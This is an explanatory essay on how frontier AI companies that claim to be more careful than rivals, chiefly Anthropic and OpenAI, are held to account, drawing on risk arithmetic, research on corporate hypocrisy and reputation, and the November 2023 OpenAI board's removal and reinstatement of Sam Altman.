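# How founders and executives are held to account when their company claims to be more responsible than its competitors

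## The argument for building a dangerous technology more carefully, and why it raises the standard

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the time. Some of their founders have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and have gone on to build it. They usually argue that others would build it anyway, and less carefully. A company makes a responsibility claim when it argues that it should develop a dangerous technology because it will do so more carefully than its competitors. The best-known companies to have made such a claim are OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

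Many businesses advertise their ethics, but few give them as their reason for being in business. A clothing brand that dropped its promise of decent factories could still say that people want clothes. An AI company that claims to be more careful than its rivals can point to the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, but most of those benefits would also come from a rival's model. Its case for existing therefore depends mainly on its care. Boards, employees, courts, investors, outside evaluators and critics have all tried to find out whether that care is real, with very unequal powers to do so.

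### The steps of the argument

Set out in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Someone will build the technology whether or not this company does.
2. How much harm it causes depends on how carefully the builder works.
3. This company will work more carefully than the companies that would otherwise lead.
4. So this company should build it.

OpenAI set out an early version of this argument in its Charter of April 2018. The company feared that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race that left no time for adequate precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It believed it had to work at the cutting edge because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shared its values, took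 safety seriously and came close to AGI first. This promise follows from the argument, because a company that builds AGI on the grounds that it is more careful than the rest loses that reason once somebody equally careful is ahead.

Anthropic's founders applied the argument to OpenAI. In a May 2024 profile, TIME reported that Dario Amodei discussed leaving OpenAI with several colleagues in 2020, when he was its vice president for research. One person who spoke with him at the time said he distrusted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. When the magazine asked for his reasons, Amodei said of his co-founders that "it all comes down to trust" and shared values. He would not say whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI.

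In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. Some of the worst problems might appear only in models close to human ability, it said, so safety researchers needed such models to study. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Vox in July 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models". Frontier models are expensive, so Anthropic also needed capital, and it sought up to $5 billion over two years, according to a leaked pitch deck from that year. Vox observed that one could find this reasoning "more than a little self-serving".

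Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, restated this argument in two essays in the autumn of 2026. In September, he made the point that others will build the technology anyway, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that abstaining forgoes the benefits of AI or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November, he argued that care matters. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ..." and on the societies that govern it, and he rejected the idea that AI is a throw of dice with fixed odds. He concluded that by building carefully, Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. He added that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

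Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, found no explanation in the essay of why Amodei holds that belief, or any reason to expect that he would find out if it were false and then stop. This matters because a promise to stop on discovering a fact depends on someone looking for it and being willing to report it.

### Race to the top

Anthropic also argues for a "race to the top", its name for competing at the frontier while adopting safety practices that rivals then feel pressure to copy. Amodei describes several ways this could happen. Competitors can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract good staff, and other employers match them. Published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Amodei insists that "race to the top" does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

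His main evidence concerns hiring. He writes that many of the candidates who joined Anthropic did so because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, and he has more reason than anyone to believe it. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

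Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar documents. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, cautions that the resemblance does not prove Anthropic influenced them, since all the companies faced the same regulatory pressure and might have written similar policies without its example. Separating the two explanations would require cases where a rival adopted a practice that no regulator was asking for, soon after Anthropic had gained staff or customers by it. Amodei says he has seen such cases but does not name the companies.

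He concedes that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz argues from this that if a company can raise other companies' standards from second place, it has less reason to be first, and that by racing for the lead it pushes others to race towards superintelligence too.

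### A worked example

Simple arithmetic makes the conditions of the argument easier to see. Let *p* be the probability that the company's entry changes who leads, so that the careful company is in front where a rival would otherwise have been. Entry then lowers the total risk only if

*p* × (risk if a rival leads − risk if the careful company leads) > risk added by a faster race.

These numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that *p* is 0.25 and that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a rival leads and 6% if the careful company does. Entry then lowers the risk by 0.25 × 4, or 1 percentage point. If the careful company's risk is really 9%, the reduction is only 0.25 points. Suppose also that a faster race adds half a point to the risk.

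| Chance that entry changes the leader | Risk if the careful company leads | Gain from entry (points) | Gain minus the cost of the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.10 | 6% | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The company in the middle row is more careful than its rival, but the world would still be safer without it. To break even, it would need a margin of care equal to the added risk divided by *p*, a margin of two points here. The company in the bottom row has the same margin as the one in the top row, but it has so many competitors that its entry seldom changes who leads.

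The argument depends heavily on the premise that somebody will build the technology anyway. Suppose that without the company there is one chance in ten that nobody builds the dangerous system, and that the company's entry removes that chance. The risk without the company is then 90% of 10%, or 9%. With the company, there is a 25% chance that the system carries the company's 6% risk and a 75% chance that it carries a rival's 10% risk, which also averages 9%. The company's entry therefore doesn't reduce the risk, even though the company is as careful as before and the calculation leaves out any harm from the race.

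The calculation also assumes that the outcome depends only on how careful the leader is. Amodei himself says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report of November 2026. If a careless rival reaches the same capability a few months later, it adds its own risk to the leader's, unless the leader has used those months to build defences or change the rules for everyone.

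A race to the top would count in the company's favor. If its example lowers the risk from its rivals by one point even when they lead, that adds 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 points to its benefit, which is enough to justify the company in the middle row. Whether the company should exist therefore depends heavily on whether this influence is real, which is why Dubach's doubt about cause matters.

Entering the field can do harm in ways other than speeding up the race. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, argues that Anthropic makes building AI respectable: "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Other critics fear that a visibly careful company leads governments to think that no law is needed. Nobody has measured either effect, but both count against entry, as the faster race does,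 and both grow with the company's reputation.

### Why the standard rises

A company that justifies building a dangerous technology by promising to be more careful than its competitors has to keep that promise. If it turns out to be only average, it has lost its reason for entering, but whatever it added to the race remains. "Everyone in the industry does this" may be a fair defence for a company that never claimed to be careful, because the public expected no better. A company that entered on the promise of greater care would be admitting that it had broken that promise.

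This standard differs from the legal one. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei accepts that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care, and he opposes any bill that would weaken such liability. Every company owes that duty, but one that claims to be more responsible than its competitors promises more. Amodei himself said in November 2026 that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

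Outsiders can see very little of this care, because much of it consists of what a company decides not to do, or does later than it could have. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter post of December 2026, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date before the six-week delay or will see the training start, and that the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The public cannot inspect a training run the way a buyer can inspect a car before paying for it, and if the care proves inadequate, people who bought nothing may be harmed. It is therefore reasonable to ask the company for more evidence than one would ask of a seller whose goods can be inspected.

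People also work for, fund and listen to the company because of the claim. Dario Amodei's account of hiring implies that some staff chose Anthropic for its practices. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told Vox that the company warned investors who cared only about returns that it might not suit them, and Anthropic raised $450 million a few weeks later. TIME found that many people concerned with AI safety gave Dario Amodei more credit than Altman and other executives who issued the same warnings. The company's employees, its funders and the legislators who listened all relied on its word, and can fairly ask whether the company has kept it. Research on corporate hypocrisy suggests that audiences often judge a company that breaks such a claim more harshly than one that behaves the same way but never made the claim.

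A founder who has described the danger also cannot plead ignorance of it. In October 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei about Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding* reports that she based part of her case on his own words, including his warning that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom". She also quoted the company's statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission that its models could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

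### Accountability

Warren's letter is a demand for an explanation, which is only part of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a board, court, parliament or profession. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If any of these elements is missing, the relationship is something weaker, such as publicity or consultation.

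In later work, Bovens separated accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. An executive has the virtue when he is open and answers his critics. The mechanism requires someone who can make him answer and can act on the answer. An executive who publishes a frank essay shows the virtue, but he chose the subject and no reader can make him write another.

The delay in training shows that where a company makes a claim affects whether critics believe it. Before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches is hostile to the company and distrusts its dates, but believes that it did delay something, because a regulator or a court could punish it for a false statement in a prospectus.

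Anthropic's founders tried to build a forum into the company. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect and remove a majority of its directors. Anthropic's board and other insiders chose the first trustees, according to Vox, and the trustees choose their successors without an executive veto. On paper this meets much of Bovens's definition, since a board can question and dismiss a chief executive. But TIME concluded that power still lay with "a small, unaccountable group", and doubted whether the public could sue directors who neglected safety. The trustees may hold the executives to account, but the people who would suffer from a failure have no comparable way to hold the trustees to account.

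### Costly signals

A forum with weak powers of inspection has to draw inferences from what it can see. A costly signal is an action that is evidence of a trait because it would not be worthwhile for someone without the trait. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot observe ability directly, but if education is harder for less able people, a degree can separate the able from the rest. This works only if the reward for being believed is large enough to justify the signal for people who have the trait, but too small to justify it for people who lack it.

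Anthropic finished training its first chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, and Amodei decided to withhold it for further safety testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME judged that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and reported that many people in AI safety read it as a sign that the company put safety before money. Amodei said of the decision that "it's not totally clear-cut", since the race began anyway.

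A delay loses a company roughly the same revenue whether it is careful or careless. A careful company also values the lower risk that results, while a careless one values only the reputation. Delay therefore works as a signal of care as long as the reputation is worth less than the lost revenue. Once staff, customers and investors begin to reward a reputation for safety generously, a careless company may also find delay worthwhile, and observers can no longer tell the two apart.

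This creates a tension with the race to the top, which depends on rivals finding that responsible practices are good for business. Their motives hardly matter for that purpose, since a safeguard that a company adopts to attract engineers still protects people. But as visible care becomes more profitable, it becomes weaker evidence of how a company behaves when nobody is watching. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise cannot measure the market's opinion of the essay. The rise still makes it hard to call the announcement a sacrifice based on its cost alone. Amodei argues that the delay is substantial because leads in the industry are short, which is a stronger argument than one based on cost.

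### Objections to a higher standard

Holding companies to a higher standard the more they promise may leave a company that pledges a great deal and keeps most of it worse off than one that pledges nothing. If so, prudent executives will stop making pledges. Companies that speak openly about danger are also criticised from more than one side. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was frightening officials into making rules that would favour it. Albergotti thought the charge was wrong and the founders were sincere.

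The higher standard is partly justified because the company benefited from its promise, and critics remain free to condemn a rival that promised nothing for the harm it does. But attention is limited, and the company that publishes the most gives critics the most to criticize, so it may still draw more criticism than its rivals. A legal minimum for all companies would help more than gentler criticism of one of them. Amodei similarly writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

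Others complain that critics measure the company against an ideal, when it claimed only to be better than its rivals. They are right about the claim, and a critic who says that Anthropic has broken its word should show that it fell short of its promises or of its competitors. But being better than the competition is not enough to justify entering the field, as the middle row of the table shows. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post of October 2026, that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". An engineer can use the comparison with rivals to choose an employer, but a favourable ranking does little to settle whether the company makes the world safer by existing.

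The hardest objection is that scrutiny may reduce safety. Some people in AI safety debates argue that having to justify its decisions slows everything a company does, and that a company that believes its absence would be dangerous could hold its critics to an equally high standard. They add that critics often rely on an impression of what the company once implied instead of a commitment it made, and that nobody appointed these critics to speak for humanity. The usual reply is that anyone who builds something that might kill people owes those people firm commitments and an explanation of any departure from them, and that critics impose no comparable risk.

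The worked example helps show when the objection succeeds. Suppose that scrutiny costs the company some of its lead, so that *p* falls from 0.25 to 0.20. If the company's risk really is 6%, the gain from entry drops from 1 point to 0.8, and scrutiny would have to bring the risk down to 5% to make up the loss. If its risk is really 9%, and scrutiny brings it down to 8%, the gain rises from 0.25 points to 0.4. Scrutiny is therefore most likely to do harm when the company is already as careful as it says. Outsiders cannot know that in advance, and a company that asks them to hold back for this reason is asking them to assume what they want to check. The company can fairly ask critics to quote the commitment they have in mind accurately, since a vague accusation takes up its time and gives it nothing to correct.

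## Studies of how companies that profess high standards are judged when they fail

When a company falls short of the high standards it has professed, people may punish it more than a company that promised nothing, because they feel misled. They may also punish it less, because they assume that such a decent company had an excuse. Psychologists and marketing researchers, who mostly run experiments, have often found that audiences dislike a hypocrite more than a plain wrongdoer. Management scholars, who study share prices, sales and court records, have found both effects.

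### When the promise comes before the failure

*Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009) defines the term as the belief that a firm "claims to be something that it is not". Because the definition depends on what an audience believes, a company can seem hypocritical without having meant to deceive anyone.

In their first experiment, participants read a company's statement about its social standards and a report of conduct that contradicted it. Participants saw more hypocrisy when the statement came before the conduct than when it came afterwards. The more hypocrisy they saw, the less responsible they thought the company was and the less they liked it. In either order, the contradiction raised enough suspicion that making a statement could do the company more harm than good. The order may matter because people treat an early statement as proof that the company knew the standard when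 it broke it, whereas a company that speaks afterwards may have learned something from its conduct.

The second experiment varied how abstract the company's statement was. "We care about the environment" is hard to contradict, while a promise to cut a particular kind of waste by a particular date is easy to check. Vague wording made a company seem less hypocritical if it made the statement before the bad news, but not if it was responding to the news. This is a problem for anyone who wants companies to make promises that outsiders can test, because a company that cares only about its reputation will choose vague promises if audiences punish it only for breaking specific ones.

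### The false signal

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people resent hypocrites for the good reputation they gain by condemning a misdeed, which falsely implies that they do not commit it themselves. This differs from explanations based on hypocrites' inconsistency, lack of self-control or knowing wrongdoing. Anyone can condemn a misdeed without giving anything up, so a dislike of people who use condemnation to mislead may be part of what keeps it believable.

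The team ran five experiments, the first with 619 people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. It used stories about doping in a track team, cheating in a chemistry exam, missing a deadline and infidelity. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misdeed, but only when they knew nothing about how the character behaved. In the second experiment, condemning the misdeed improved a character's reputation more than saying outright that she did not commit it.

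The third experiment, with 451 participants, compared hypocrites with liars. In one story, Becky and a friend discuss an acquaintance who downloads music illegally. Becky says that this is morally wrong in one version, says that she doesn't do it herself in another, and has no reported reply in a third. She then downloads music illegally. The other stories concerned dodging jury duty, ignoring a mother's phone calls and wasting paper. Participants rated each character on qualities such as honesty, likeability and goodness, and the researchers averaged the ratings. A replication in 2018 used the same stories with 338 people.

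| What the character said before the misdeed | Average rating, original | Average rating, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing reported | 44.8 | 46.7 |
| Denied doing it | 36.2 | 36.1 |
| Condemned it | 32.1 | 34.6 |

Although every character in the table committed the same act, the hypocrites in the original experiment scored 12.7 points below the characters with no reported reply. That is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call a large effect. The replication found almost the same gap, 12 points. The gap between hypocrites and liars was only 4.1 points in the original (about a quarter of a standard deviation) and 1.5 points in the replication, small enough to be random variation. The replication would have needed about 460 people to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the original one. It is therefore fairly safe to say that people judge a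 hypocrite more harshly than a silent wrongdoer, but it is still uncertain whether they also prefer an outright liar to a hypocrite.

The experiments involved small offences by invented characters. Nobody in the stories depended on Becky's opinion of music piracy, and the participants lost nothing when she turned out to be insincere. The experiments isolate the effect of the false signal well, but they can't be used to predict how large that effect would be if a company's customers had paid for the promise.

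### Admitting the fault

If people object to the false signal, someone who condemns a misdeed while admitting that she sometimes commits it should escape the extra penalty. Jordan and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment and found that such "honest hypocrites" were judged no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Jordan, the first author, called the degree of forgiveness "striking" and took it to mean that the false signal explains all of the dislike.

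In the fifth experiment, characters condemned a misdeed they committed themselves, then confessed to an unrelated one that was just as serious. The confession did not help them, which ruled out the possibility that participants were rewarding humility. An admission has to concern the conduct the speaker condemned to cancel the false signal.

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz had found something similar for companies. In their third experiment, the company warned its audience that they might hear bad news about it, a technique that marketing researchers call inoculation. The warning made the company seem less hypocritical, whether its statement about its standards came before or after the conduct that contradicted it.

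Both results concern people who are candid before their audience feels misled. The honest hypocrite admits to the behaviour while condemning it, so she never enjoys a reputation she doesn't deserve. A company that confesses after a journalist exposes it has already benefited from its claim, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that it would be forgiven in the same way.

Candour can also backfire. *On Being Honest about Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog, Landy and Levine, 2023) compared people who take an absolute stand on honesty, which most will eventually break, with people who admit that lying is sometimes acceptable. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers explain that hypocrisy harmed speakers somewhat, but admitting that lying can be acceptable harmed them more.

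This finding is compatible with the one about honest hypocrites because the speakers admit different things. The honest hypocrite upholds the rule and admits breaking it, whereas Huppert's speaker says that the rule has exceptions. Audiences appear to forgive a lapse more readily than a weaker standard. Speakers therefore have a reason to go on stating a strict rule that they do not expect to follow, which the researchers offer as one explanation of why hypocrisy is so common.

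### Car recalls and the liability of a good reputation

*The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) examines recalls in the American car industry from 1975 to 1999 to see whether customers act on the kind of opinions that experiments record. It tests two competing predictions. The first is that a recall should hurt a highly regarded maker more, because buyers expect few defects in its cars and so are more surprised. The second is that such a maker might survive a recall that would ruin a less regarded one, because reputations change slowly.

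The data supported the first prediction, that carmakers with better reputations would suffer a larger market penalty for their recalls. The size of the difference depended partly on how easily buyers could find a substitute, and on whether the carmaker was a specialist or sold a broad range of cars.

This penalty does not require hypocrisy. A carmaker with a good name for quality may have done its honest best, and buyers can turn away because the car is worse than they expected, without feeling cheated. The recall data are therefore good evidence that high expectations can drive buyers away when a product falls short, but they are weak evidence that people punish insincerity.

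Later work complicates comparisons between admired and ordinary makers. Cavazos, Rutherford and Shahzad (2023), in *Attribute-based product reputation as a market signal*, analysed 17,879 recalls by 15 manufacturers between 1967 and 2016. They treat a product's reputation as creating expectations both inside and outside the company. If reputation also changes what a maker chooses to recall, and how soon, the two groups' recalls may differ to begin with. Majid and Rhee (2018), in *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls*, add that a product's reputation can have the opposite effect to its maker's reputation, a difference that a single reputation score would hide.

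*Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019) examines insincerity more directly. It combines two experiments with ten years of data on 3,308 firms, and finds that consumers bought less from companies that falsely claimed to follow responsible practices. Each method makes up for a weakness in the other. An experiment can show that the false claim causes the reaction, but not that shoppers would remember it in a shop. Sales data show real purchases, but a company that makes false claims may also lose customers for other reasons, such as poor management.

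### Good works as insurance

Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2008), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, found that a good reputation can protect a company. They tested a theory that good works build goodwill, which acts like insurance when something goes wrong. People who think well of a company's motives interpret bad news about it more kindly and so go easier on it.

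The three researchers used an event study, a standard method in finance for measuring how investors react to news. The analyst first estimates how a company's shares usually move with the market, then compares this estimate with what happened when the news came out:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return, given how the market moved.

If a company's shares fall by 3% on a day when an analyst would expect a 1% fall based on the market's movement, the abnormal return is −2%. The analyst adds up the abnormal returns over the days around the news to estimate how much it cost shareholders.

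The study covered 178 negative legal or regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. The researchers distinguished good works for society at large, which they called institutional, from good works for trading partners, which they called technical. Companies with a record of institutional activity lost less value when such an action became public, but technical activity gave no such protection. This is possibly because investors and others see generosity to people a company doesn't trade with as evidence of character, and good treatment of customers or suppliers as ordinary business.

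Investors, however, are forecasting financial results, so a smaller fall in the share price may mean that they expected regulators and customers to be lenient, as the theory holds, or that they thought the company had better lawyers or enough cash to settle. *Corporate Social Performance and Firm Risk* (2001), a meta-analysis, found that companies with a better social record carried less financial risk, and that social record and risk each seemed to influence the other. A financially secure company can afford more good works, so some of their apparent insurance effect may come from the security that paid for them.

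### Discrimination suits

In *Order in the Court*, McDonnell and King (2018) analysed more than 500 employment discrimination suits brought between 1998 and 2008 and found both protection and penalty. They examined separately whether the court held the company liable and, if it did, how heavily it punished the company.

Prestigious companies sued for discrimination were less likely to be found liable than less prestigious ones, but they received heavier punishments when they lost. The researchers call the protection a "halo effect" and the extra punishment a "halo tax". They argue that judges and juries expect better of an admired employer, so they find it hard to believe that it discriminates, but view the offence more harshly once the facts are settled.

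Prestige can still benefit a company overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary company has a 40% chance of losing a suit and pays $1 million if it does. Its expected cost is $400,000. A prestigious company with a 30% chance of losing and a penalty of $1.25 million has an expected cost of $375,000. Prestige would become a disadvantage only if the halo tax raised the penalty above $1.33 million. In Ayshford's *How Prestige Can Benefit Companies in Court*, King said that, overall, employees are "at a real disadvantage".

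Part of the halo tax could come from which cases end in a finding of liability. If courts give prestigious companies the benefit of the doubt in close cases, the ones they do hold liable will tend to be those with the clearest evidence against them, and perhaps the worst conduct. Those companies would then pay more on average even if courts punished equal offences equally. Prestigious companies could also be found liable less often because they can hire better lawyers and may settle their weakest cases early. The pattern still matters to an employee with a claim, but these other explanations make it less certain that admiration is the cause.

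### When a reputation protects and when it costs

Ordinary reasoning about evidence can produce both the insurance and the liability. Suppose people think an admired company has an 80% chance of being careful and an ordinary company has a 50% chance. The table uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to show how far each estimate should fall after bad news. The figures are hypothetical.

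| The bad news | Admired company | Ordinary company |
|---|---|---|
| Happens to 10% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones | 80% → 67% | 50% → 33% |
| Happens to 1% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones | 80% → 17% | 50% → 5% |

In the top row the news is ambiguous, because careful companies often suffer it too. The admired company loses 13 points of trust and the ordinary one loses 17. In the bottom row the news is damning, and the admired company loses 63 points while the ordinary one loses 45. The admired company loses more here because it had more trust to lose and the evidence was strong enough to remove most of it.

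The company studies fit this pattern reasonably well. Godfrey and colleagues studied regulators' actions, which may rest on disputed charges, and found that a good reputation protected companies. Rhee and Haunschild studied recalls, which establish that a product has a defect, and found that companies with a good reputation were penalized more. In the discrimination suits, a good reputation protected companies until the court found against them, and then it increased the penalty.

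But the table cannot explain the experiments on hypocrisy. In both of its rows, people end up trusting the admired company more than the ordinary one, whereas Jordan's participants rated hypocrites well below people who had done the same things but said nothing. Because the behavior was the same, a changed view of the hypocrites' habits could not account for such low ratings. The participants must also have been penalizing the deception itself.

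Whether a company incurs that penalty probably depends on whether it failed at the very thing it professed. If a company funds hospitals and then breaks a tax rule, it has not contradicted itself, and people may still see its gifts as evidence of good character. The gifts would protect its reputation less if its negligence forced a hospital to close. The insurance finding is consistent with this, since the protection came from generosity to society at large and the bad news involved many kinds of legal and regulatory trouble. A direct test, which that study does not provide, would compare companies that committed the same offence, some of which had professed high standards on that subject and some on another.

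Judgments also depend on whether the failure looks intentional. *Effect of Matching Between the Adopted Corporate Response Strategy*, a study of how companies answer charges of hypocrisy, sums up earlier research by saying that a first statement sets a standard, and that people see a breach as a moral offence when they think it was intentional. Dong and colleagues (2021) found that people judge competent hypocrites more severely because the mismatch between their words and deeds looks more deliberate and self-interested. This held even when their competence was unrelated to the subject of the hypocrisy. A company known for its skill will therefore find it harder to pass off a broken promise as a mistake.

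*Well Known or Well Liked?*, an article on reputation at the start of a crisis, contrasts Tesla with Volkswagen. Tesla's shares fell by about 30% after a video showed one of its cars on fire, but reached new highs within months. Volkswagen also had a good reputation, but it suffered badly when it was caught selling diesel cars as clean while fitting them with software that cheated emissions tests. Nobody thought Tesla had intended the fire, whereas Volkswagen had deliberately done the opposite of what it advertised. Two cases cannot settle the matter, and the companies differed in many other ways, but the outcomes are consistent with the research.

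Judgments also depend on who is judging. Shareholders care mainly about what a failure will cost them, while a car buyer may care only whether the next car will be sound. A court applies a legal standard unrelated to what the company promised in its advertising. The same person can act in all three roles and reach a different verdict in each. *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy?*, an account of research that London Business School published in 2024, reports that people are quicker to accuse their enemies of hypocrisy and to defend their allies, partly by disagreeing about whether two actions are alike. A charge of hypocrisy from a company's rival is therefore weaker evidence than the same charge from a former supporter.

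The participants in most of the experiments were strangers to the company who read a short story, so their answers show how people react to a broken promise they never relied on. An employee who took a lower salary because of the promise has a stronger reason for anger, but he also has friends at the company and his own decision to defend, so he may be slower to believe the promise was false.

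## OpenAI's board removes its chief executive, November 2023

OpenAI's founders had given its board the power to dismiss the chief executive if he put the company's mission at risk. On 17 November 2023 the board used that power to dismiss Sam Altman because it no longer trusted what he told it. Within five days he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were losing their seats.

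### A board with a duty to the mission

In 2019 the OpenAI non-profit set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The non-profit's board governed both, and its duty was to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Investors could earn a return but could not vote on who sat on the board, and Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat. In its statement on the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) noted that most directors were independent and that the independent ones held no equity in the company.

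On paper, OpenAI's board was a stronger forum, in Bovens's sense, than most companies have, because its directors could dismiss the chief executive even if doing so lowered the company's value. An ordinary board is elected by shareholders, who seldom want to lose a chief executive who is making them money.

By the autumn of 2023, departures had reduced OpenAI's board to six people: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it did not seem feasible until most of the board was "not obviously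 friendly with Sam". If Altman and Brockman both objected, a majority would need the votes of all four other directors.

### From 17 to 21 November

On Thursday 16 November, the four signed the document that ended Altman's employment, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). On Friday they announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned that day, and three more people, including the director of research, left within hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

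Over the weekend Altman and his supporters negotiated for his return. On Sunday the directors said their decision to remove him was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". That night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman.

More than 750 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer. They complained that the way the board had dismissed Altman had "undermined our mission and company". Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. On Monday morning Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign".

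On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair of a new board that also included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to keep his seat. Altman did not immediately get his seat back. Sutskever also lost his seat, and Altman wrote that the company was discussing how Sutskever could continue working there, Fortune (2023) reported.

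### Toner's public account

In its November statements, the board gave no example of anything Altman had concealed. In December Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that the directors had acted "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", as Fortune (2023) reported. She also accused the company of trying to intimidate her into restoring him.

Toner first described Altman's conduct in detail in public in May 2024, six months after he returned to his post. According to Fortune (2024), she said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already discussing "pretty seriously" whether to fire him. She had an obvious interest in defending her decision, and she gave this account in an interview, where nobody could cross-examine her.

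### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee and chose the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the company released a summary of the findings but not the report (OODAloop, 2024).

According to the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the November statement had accurately described the board's decision and its reasons. It found that the board had dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had the discretion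 to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board then expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

This is OpenAI's own position, written by a committee of two people who had joined the board as part of the deal that restored Altman and who had reason to want the matter closed. Sutskever testified that he knew of nothing to make him doubt their independence, though he was too far removed from the review to judge it. The summary does not simply exonerate Altman, because if the statement of 17 November was accurate, the directors did believe he had not been candid with them. But WilmerHale's reported findings do not settle whether they were right, and without the report outsiders cannot check what the lawyers concluded about any particular incident.

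### Testimony under oath

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company over its turn towards profit, and much more came out when the people involved answered questions under oath. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims in May 2026. The verdict did not decide whether the board had been right about Altman.

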